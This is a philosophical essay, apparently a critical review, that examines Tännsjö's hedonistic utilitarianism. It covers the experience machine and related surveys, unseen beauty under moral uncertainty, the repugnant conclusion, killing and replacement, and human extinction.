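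Tännsjö says "without hesitation" that the doctor did the right thing, however small the improvement in the carpenter's life. This implies that having one's will respected has no value in itself, since otherwise some improvements would be too small to make up for its loss. In reply to the objection that the doctor frustrated the man's wishes, Tännsjö distinguishes a feeling of frustration, which the carpenter never has, from a mere mismatch between what he once wanted and what happened.

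But the carpenter's thanks prove little, since the drug produced the man who gives them. Most readers probably approve because he gets to see his children and loses a crippling fear. Their approval would be much less certain if he gained only one slightly nicer afternoon a year, yet Tännsjö needs them to approve in that case too. Even if drugging the carpenter amounts to replacing him with a somewhat happier man, Tännsjö sees nothing wrong in that as such, which is further than most readers will go. He says that if his own wife were exchanged for a very similar woman, it would be irrational for his feelings to change when he found out (p. 107).

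Tännsjö also imagines a man who freely undergoes brain surgery, after which an implanted device controls all his decisions. The man likes the decisions, others look after him well, and he is slightly happier than before. Joel Feinberg had said that such contentment would not be recognisably human happiness. Tännsjö answers that, if so, the man is not human either and has nothing to complain about. This case isolates the loss of autonomy better than the carpenter's does, but Tännsjö gives anyone who finds it horrible little reason to change their mind.

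### From autonomy to everything else

Even if Tännsjö is right that autonomy has no value in itself, it does not follow that achievement, knowledge, deep personal relations and contact with reality have none either. He draws this conclusion because autonomy is built into them (p. 115), but something can be necessary for a valuable thing without being valuable itself. For example, nobody can feel pleasure without being alive, yet hedonists think that pleasure has intrinsic value and that merely being alive has none.

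Tännsjö also makes the stronger argument that if it makes no difference whether we make our own friends or someone manipulates us into friendship, then the friendship itself cannot matter. This inference is doubtful too. A child whose parents trick her into learning algebra still knows algebra, and a perfectionist may value that knowledge however she came by it. More importantly, the carpenter's case does not test whether relationships matter in themselves. After eating the cake, he travels to see his real children, and a perfectionist who values close relationships can approve of the cake for that reason. A proper test needs a case in which the pleasure remains but the relationships are gone.

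### The experience machine

Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you felt you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really floating in a tank. Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in, and that our refusal shows that something besides experience matters to us.

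Tännsjö doubts Nozick's prediction that we would refuse to plug in. Those who refuse may distrust the people who run the machine, or dislike a choice they cannot reverse. Many people already take alcohol and other drugs they know to be dangerous, so they might also use a perfect machine that they could leave. His more important objection is that Nozick begs the question by assuming that what we want is a guide to what is good for us. That is preferentialism, which Tännsjö has just rejected. Nozick saw the problem and wrote in *The Examined Life* (1989) that connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it. Tännsjö replies that Nozick then has no argument and is simply stating his position (p. 112).

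The charge is unfair by Tännsjö's own standards. He defends his theory by its power to explain our considered judgements, and one of these is that life in the machine would be worse. That judgement can be evidence that the life is worse without making it worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: reality matters to many people for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it has value of its own. Tännsjö reasons similarly when he says that pleasure's being good explains our judgement that it is good. The dispute is then about whether something else better explains why people refuse to enter the machine.

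Philosophers have since tested this with surveys. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that ignored the terms of the case, such as that the machine might break down. Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by telling people that they were already in a machine and could leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that in De Brigard's survey 87 per cent would rather stay than wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent would rather stay than wake up as a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard took this to show that people prefer the life they know, whether or not it is real. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still appeals to this status quo bias, along with aversion to risk.

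Weijers tried to remove the bias with a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must now choose one for good. Nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5 per cent of participants chose the machine. Rowland noticed that this result need not support hedonism, because the machine also offered Boris far more pleasure, and someone who values both pleasure and reality could easily choose it. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people, of whom 73 chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

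Rowland's result is the most damaging for Tännsjö. If hedonism is true, the two lives are equally good, so the answers should have split roughly evenly, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A preference for the familiar cannot explain the result, because Boris is equally used to both. A hedonist could still argue, much as Matthew Silverstein did in 2000, that we learned to care about reality because it usually brings more pleasure, and that we keep caring about it even when it doesn't. That may be true, but one could explain away any judgement this way, including some that Tännsjö relies on.

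Professional philosophers mostly side with Nozick. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* questioned 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, and according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77 per cent of those who answered the question would not enter the machine and 13 per cent would. Their expertise may not count for much here, because the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2018 study by Guido Löhr in which 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality imagined the case incorrectly, against 39 per cent of laypeople. The PhilPapers survey also asked what people would do, not which life would be better for them, and the two answers can differ for someone with a family.

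On well-being itself, 13 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards hedonism or a similar view based on experience, 19 per cent favoured the satisfaction of desires, and 53 per cent favoured an "objective list" of goods. Objective-list views include what Tännsjö calls perfectionism, so the kind of view he dismisses by appealing to autonomy is now by far the most popular of the three.

### Mill's higher pleasures

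A hedonist might try to avoid endorsing the experience machine by ranking pleasures. John Stuart Mill held that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others, and that the higher of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, apart from any feeling of moral obligation. By this test, the pleasures of an autonomous life might be higher than those of a brain in a tank.

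Tännsjö accepts Mill's test in principle, as long as the "decided preference" is a considered judgement of value, not just a wish. But he knows of no one who has carried it out, and guesses that most people would pick whichever pleasure was more intense or lasted longer, whether it came from poetry or from pushpin, a children's game that Bentham made famous. If two judges disagreed, he adds, we could always say that they had not had the same experience (p. 113). That makes the test useless to both sides. By 2007 Tännsjö had become stricter, and held that anyone who follows Mill relies on non-hedonistic intuitions and is no longer a hedonist. This fits his theory better, because on that theory one pleasure can be "higher" than another only in how good it feels and for how long.

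### Beauty that nobody sees

G. E. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever live in or see, one with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other a heap of filth. He could not help thinking it better that the beautiful world should exist. Sidgwick had denied that beauty is worth producing if nobody contemplates it. Glover agreed with Sidgwick, and remarked that if he saw Moore leaning from a train to spray paint on the walls of a dark tunnel, he would join in only out of politeness.

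Tännsjö thinks that neither side has a good argument, so he asks how we could know that something is good in itself. He argues that we know this about pleasure by introspection. When we are happy, we notice directly that the experience is pleasant and that it is good in itself, and we then infer that its pleasantness makes it good (p. 118). He thinks we have no such access to the value of an unseen landscape. Lars Bergström had suggested to him that we observe beauty, and its goodness, when we listen to music. Tännsjö answers that such judgements mostly express our own enjoyment or upbringing, which is why people disagree about them so much, while almost everyone agrees that severe suffering is bad.

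Tännsjö needs to show that nothing other than pleasure is good, and introspecting on pleasure cannot establish that. Introspection may well support the claim that pleasure is good, but most of his opponents accept this.

Tännsjö relies here on the methodological principle that we should not sacrifice known values for merely speculative ones. Moore was willing to punish criminals for the sake of a better "organic whole", even where the punishment deters nobody, and Tännsjö finds this irrational and cruel. The principle is attractive in that case, but it fits less well with his own verdict on torture, which weighs a known agony against gains counted in a unit whose existence he admits is a conjecture.

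An obvious objection to the principle is that if something might be enormously valuable, we should give it some weight even if we doubt that it is valuable at all. Tännsjö grants this, but denies that we could ever know that a speculative value would be large if it were real. He argues that if we are unsure whether something is a value, its size might be zero, and if it might be zero, it might also be close to zero (p. 124).

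This confuses doubt about whether a thing has value with doubt about how much value it would have. I can be unsure whether my lottery ticket has won and still know how large the prize is. We don't know how much beauty would be worth, but we can still have reason to give it weight. A common proposal in work on moral uncertainty is to multiply the value a thing would have on each view by the probability of that view, and add the results. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that unseen beauty is worth nothing, and gives a 9 per cent chance to its being worth 1 unit and a 1 per cent chance to its being worth 10,000. Its expected value is 0 + 0.09 + 100, or 100.09 units. So although the value of unseen beauty might well be zero or close to zero, as Tännsjö says, we should not ignore it.

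Tännsjö would have done better to attack the proposal's numbers. It is unclear how to compare a unit of beauty on Moore's view with a unit of pleasure on Tännsjö's. And if a 1 per cent chance can dominate the sum, anyone can demand sacrifices by inventing a value and declaring it huge. These are recognised problems for the proposal and good reasons for caution when real people would have to suffer. But in Moore's example no one's pleasure is at stake in either world, so a rule against sacrificing known values does not apply. To deny that the beautiful world is better, Tännsjö needs the stronger principle that we should reject any value for which we know of no good reason, and he allows that some readers will find it too strong.

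## A crowded world: population size and the long-term future

If pleasure is the only good, one way to improve the world is to add people who will enjoy their lives. Tännsjö accepts the total view, on which a population is better if it has more total well-being, however many people share it. He therefore accepts what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of very happy lives.

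### The zero point

Tännsjö needs no zero point between good and bad lives when the same people exist whatever the agent does. In the doctor's choice between Anna and Erik, visiting Erik gave a total of 10 and visiting Anna a total of 8. If we moved the zero point up by four steps, each person's figure would fall by 4. The totals would then be 2 and 0, and visiting Erik would still be better.

The zero point matters when the options contain different numbers of people. Suppose a couple could have two children with a well-being of 6 each or three with 5 each. Having three children gives the higher total, 15 rather than 12. But if we move the zero point up by four, having two children gives the higher total, 4 rather than 3.

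Sidgwick thought there was a perfectly neutral feeling where pleasure gives way to displeasure, and he gave it the same value as being unconscious or not existing. Tännsjö agrees that we can be aware of the line between pleasure and displeasure. But nobody can learn by introspection what it is worth to be dead, so he calls Sidgwick's claim about the value of the neutral feeling a "mere stipulation" and accepts it "hesitantly" (p. 70).

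The repugnant conclusion then follows by multiplication. If ten billion people each have a lifetime well-being of 100, the total is one trillion. A trillion people with 1 each would match that total, and adding one more such person would make theirs larger. If the happy people had 1,000 each, the crowded world would need more than ten trillion people to have the larger total. Parfit calls the happy world A and the crowded one Z.

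### Which world would you choose?

Tännsjö says that there is no common-sense view of the repugnant conclusion, because ordinary people refuse to take such thought experiments seriously (p. 160). He weakens this defence a few pages later by rejecting rival theories for what they imply about Adam and Eve, which is also a thought experiment.

He also suspects that people who recoil from Z are asking which world they would rather live in. He says that if we ask this at all, we should ask it from behind a veil of ignorance, Rawls's device for making people choose without knowing who they will be. In Tännsjö's version, the choosers also don't know whether they will exist. He thinks Z then looks better, both to someone who maximises expected well-being and to someone who makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be.

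The first result follows from the set-up. Suppose there are a trillion possible people and I am equally likely to be any of them. In A, I have a 1 per cent chance of getting 100, so my expected well-being is 1. In Z, I get 1 for certain. The worlds tie because their totals are equal and my expected well-being is always the total divided by a trillion. If I knew that I would exist either way, my expected well-being would be 100 in A and 1 in Z. The second result holds only if every possible person exists in Z. If even one does not, the worst outcome in both worlds is never to exist.

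Parfit had objected that we cannot suppose that we might never exist in the actual world. Tännsjö answers that it is already hard to imagine not knowing one's own sex. In a note to *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (Tännsjö 2002), he reports a complaint from Ragnar Francén and Niklas Juth that his probabilities are arbitrary. He replies that even if they are, "In which world would I like to live?" is the wrong question. He is right, but this removes only one bad reason for preferring A.

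As with torture, Tännsjö appeals to our weak grasp of large numbers, and says that we should extend our sympathy to them "mechanically, if necessary". Parfit (2016) seems right to reply that we can understand the belief that *no* number of barely good lives would be better than many very good ones, even if we cannot imagine the numbers.

### Are ordinary lives barely worth living?

Tännsjö thinks his most important defence may be that we picture life in Z as far worse than our own when it would be much the same (p. 161). He thinks most people whose basic needs are met can live lives worth living, but they rarely rise above that level, however many gadgets they own. Bliss is brief and comes from things like requited love, creative success and drugs. The best possible world would then be crowded with people about as happy as comfortable Swedes.

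Nils Holtug, who reviewed the book for *Theoria*, objected that his own life could be significantly worse and still be worth living. Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, gives the example of a man who loses an arm, has to swap golf and tennis for chess and darts, and enjoys life much less. It is hard to believe that this man's life is no longer worth living. Tännsjö had answered such cases by reporting that members of a disabled people's organisation told him their lives were no worse than before once they had adapted. Petersen accepts that this is often true. But he had taught philosophy to people with mental illnesses, and those he talked to said their lives were significantly worse than before they fell ill but still worth living. If they were right, their earlier lives were well above zero.

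Petersen points out that a life that is neutral except for one pleasant moment is also barely worth living. Such a life is very different from a comfortable Swede's, and the total view also ranks enough of these lives above A.

Holtug and Gustaf Arrhenius also objected that the defence addresses the wrong comparison. Even if our lives are like those in Z, the question is how Z compares with A. Arrhenius asks us to suppose that everyone alive now is barely above zero, and to choose between having vastly more people at that level and having the same number of people but making them much happier. He thinks the second is obviously better. Petersen is not so sure, and asks whether it would be better to give his elderly father a drug that made him very happy for fifty more years or to have a child with an ordinary life. But if ordinary lives are barely above zero, the total view favours the drug,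 so anyone who prefers the child must have some other reason.

The defence also creates a difficulty for total utilitarians. Mulgan (2002), in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*, pointed out that they must accept a mirror image of Parfit's case. On their view, an outcome in which ten billion people live in agony at −100 each is better than one in which a little over a trillion people live at −1 each. Lives at −1 are *almost* worth living, and they are nearly as good as ours if ours are at about 1. So the closer our lives are to zero, the easier it is to accept the repugnant conclusion, but the harder it is to accept its reverse.

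*Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (Tännsjö 2020) mentions a consolation for prioritarians, who give a person's suffering more weight the worse off that person is. They also reach Mulgan's conclusion, but it takes more mildly unhappy people. Tännsjö cannot use this consolation, because he gives every unit of pleasure or pain the same weight.

### The argument by steps

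A better argument for the repugnant conclusion changes A into Z through a series of improvements. Tännsjö built it in his 2002 paper from material in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. In a simplified version, ten people have 100 each. We raise them to 101 and add ten more people at 50. The first ten gain, and the others are glad to be alive. Then we level everyone to 78, so the better-off lose 23 each and the worse-off gain 28 each. We now have twenty people at 78 instead of ten at 100, and each change looked like an improvement. If we repeat the two steps, we eventually reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

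An egalitarian may object that the newcomers create inequality. Tännsjö answers that they have no complaint, because they would not otherwise have existed. Stuart Rachels avoids the conclusion by denying that a series of improvements must end in something better. Tännsjö cannot accept this, because he thinks a better outcome always contains a larger definite amount of value.

This argument is much stronger than the ones in the 1998 book, since it does not depend on how happy we are or how well we imagine large numbers. The levelling is its weakest point. Parfit thought that as lives get worse, the best things in them disappear, so that people are left with muzak instead of Mozart. Someone who thinks that no amount of muzak makes up for losing Mozart will reject the step at which Mozart is lost.

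Tännsjö replies that this worry is about music, not population size. He imagines A as ten billion blue whales, who feed contentedly for eighty years and get 1,000 hedons each. Z is made up of ordinary people, who sleep for a third of their lives, are miserable for another third and end up with 1 hedon each. Many readers will doubt that the whales' world is better. But the repugnant conclusion is about *any* very happy population, and Tännsjö grants that a single example of an A that is better than every Z would make it false. Critics can therefore ignore the whales and rely on Parfit's example, in which A is made up of people.

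### The rival views

The alternatives to accepting the Repugnant Conclusion also have serious problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, an entry Tännsjö co-wrote, lists eight ways of dealing with the conclusion, the last being to accept it. Tännsjö briefly discusses a few of the others in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (pp. 162–163).

On Jan Narveson's person-affecting view, we act wrongly only if we wrong someone who exists at some time. Adam and Eve may then decline to have children, even if all their descendants would be extremely happy. The view can also make every option wrong. Suppose we must choose between a world containing only a miserable Eve and one containing only a miserable Adam. Whichever we choose, the only person who exists has a complaint, so we act wrongly.

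The average view ranks populations by their average well-being. If ten people have terrible lives at −10, adding ten more at −8 raises the average to −9, so the view implies that we should create more people whose lives are not worth living. Tännsjö rightly treats this as a decisive objection to the view.

On the critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold. Tännsjö calls any such threshold arbitrary. He adds that the view still implies a version of the repugnant conclusion, since a vast population just above the threshold could be better than a smaller and much happier one.

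In *Who Cares?* (Tännsjö 2021), he also points out that the view can recommend torture. If a life at 6 counts as −1, then creating 1,001 such lives is worse than having one person live in torment at −993, which counts as −1,000. Tännsjö rightly finds this absurd, but he has himself accepted torturing one person so that enough others can have gains they never notice. His charge of arbitrariness is not very strong either, because he partly stipulates his own zero point.

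### Killing and replacing

On the total view, a birth can make up for a death. Suppose someone kills a man in his sleep and nobody ever notices. Some critics claim that hedonists cannot object, since nobody feels any loss. Tännsjö replies that the killer has deprived the man of the rest of his life, and that this is a loss if it would have contained more pleasure than pain (p. 164).

But suppose the rest of the man's life would have been worth 300, and the killer also creates a new person whose life will be worth 301. If the only other option is to do neither, the killer is obliged to kill the man and create the new person. If the killer could create the new person *and* let the man live, the total would be 601, so killing him would be wrong. Tännsjö admits that in the thought experiment replacement makes the killing all right, and that this may seem disturbing.

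Tännsjö answers that real murder is different because people have evolved a strong wish to go on living and would be afraid if others could kill without being punished. Abortion, euthanasia and capital punishment do not raise the same fear. Foetuses do not fear death, people who do not want euthanasia need not ask for it, and those who commit no murder need not fear execution. Whether to allow these practices therefore depends on their side-effects. He thinks this fits common sense, since people condemn murder outright but disagree about the other practices.

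The fear that killing causes is a good reason for public rules against it, but a secret killing frightens nobody. Suppose someone secretly kills a sleeping man and creates a slightly happier person in his place. The killer acts rightly by Tännsjö's criterion of rightness, though not by the rules he would teach. Most people think the killer wrongs the sleeping man whatever happens afterwards.

Simon Knutsson extends the problem to everyone by imagining someone who could kill all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with others, such as genetically modified creatures or sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarians must call this right. If nobody saw it coming, Tännsjö could not object that the killing would cause fear, because nobody would survive to feel it.

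### The end of humanity

Tännsjö has a "very strong intuition" that it would be very wrong to exterminate humanity painlessly, even if the world could never be better than it is now (p. 162). Yet he thinks we have no good reason to believe that our species' survival is valuable in itself, and compares that belief to theological speculation (p. 119). He would not cause even slight pain to save humanity if equally happy creatures would take our place, or if our future pleasures and pains would cancel out (p. 124).

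Hedonism explains both positions. Extinction is bad because it would prevent pleasure, and it does not matter which species would have felt that pleasure. In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö imagines being the last human being, about to give way to a post-human species that is happier, more intelligent and smaller, and so needs fewer resources. He thinks it would be all right for humanity to end with him.

Tännsjö's verdict on extermination depends on the future sum being positive, and his claim that ordinary lives are barely above zero makes that less certain. In 1998 he estimated that four billion people had lives fairly obviously worth living and that at least a billion were starving. If each of the four billion has 1 and each of the billion has −3, the total is one billion. If the starving have −5 each, the total is minus one billion, and if the future would be no better, painless extermination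 would be an improvement. Tännsjö thinks the good lives "probably" weigh more. He leaves out animals, though their pleasure and pain count equally on his theory. His intuition against extermination is much firmer than this estimate, which suggests that it has another source, perhaps the belief that it is wrong to kill people who want to live.

Tännsjö gives a better reason for optimism in *Who Cares?*. Happiness makes creatures want to go on living, so natural selection should have made most of us happy, though only moderately, with our heads "just above the water". A pessimist may reply that a false belief that life is good would motivate us just as well. Tännsjö answers that the easiest way to make people believe they are happy is to make them happy, and that self-deception has drawbacks. But in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* he says that evolution gave us a wish to live so strong that many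 people act on it even when it harms them (p. 164). If natural selection can produce the wish without the happiness, people's wish to live is weak evidence that they are happy.

If the future is good on balance, then on the total view extinction is far worse than almost any other disaster. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Suppose ten billion people are alive, each with 1 unit of well-being still to come, and a trillion more would live later, with 1 unit each. If the survivors of the first war recover and those later people still live, the war destroys 9.9 billion units. Killing the remaining 1 per cent as well loses another 1,000.1 billion, because the later people would never live.

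Tännsjö applies this reasoning to global heating, while noting that nuclear war and artificial intelligence are also existential risks. He doubts that separate states will stop burning fossil fuels in time, because each gains by leaving the sacrifice to others. He therefore hopes for a global despotism that would keep the carbon in the ground. If that fails, he would accept that the last habitable country might shut out refugees so that some people survive to repopulate the planet.

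Toby Ord, whom Tännsjö quotes, warns that a single world government could lock in bad values permanently. Tännsjö needs a better answer than he gives. He defends despotism as a hardship to endure "for a while", but if most lives are only just above zero in well-being, a lasting despotism could push them below it. On the total view, that could be worse than extinction.

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright once told Tännsjö that human extinction would be a "pipa snus", a trifle, because nobody would be left to lament it. Someone who cares only about people who actually exist at some time can say this, so long as the last generation has a happy ending. Tännsjö replies that such a person must also be indifferent between creating a population with terrific lives and creating an equally large population of different people whose lives are barely worth living. The reply is good, but it does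 not establish the total view, since someone could care how good future lives are without thinking that more of them is always better.

### Later use

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021) has 29 authors, including Tännsjö and several leading writers on the long-term future, such as Ord, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves. They agree that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central aim of research on population ethics. They do not endorse the conclusion or total utilitarianism. They also quote Parfit's late admission that we cannot reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible. The paper removes an easy objection to Tännsjö's theory but does not support the theory itself.

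The signatories cite Tännsjö's papers of 2002 and 2020 but not *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*. They credit the 2002 paper with the warning against imagining ourselves in one of the populations, though he had already given it in the book. Mulgan also cites the 2002 paper, and Rocché cites a 2004 reprint of it in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*. Knutsson cites *Taking Life*. Even Tännsjö, in *Who Cares?*, refers readers to his papers on the repugnant conclusion, not to the book. In the 2020 paper he recalls spending a couple of weeks at All Souls College, Oxford, discussing hedonistic utilitarianism with Parfit while he was writing the book, but he does not cite it.

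Petersen cites the book for the claim on page 161 that our lives are much like those in Z, but he is writing about the repugnant conclusion, not humanity's future. So there is little sign that writers on the long-term future use the 1998 book directly. They know its arguments about population mainly from the 2002 paper.
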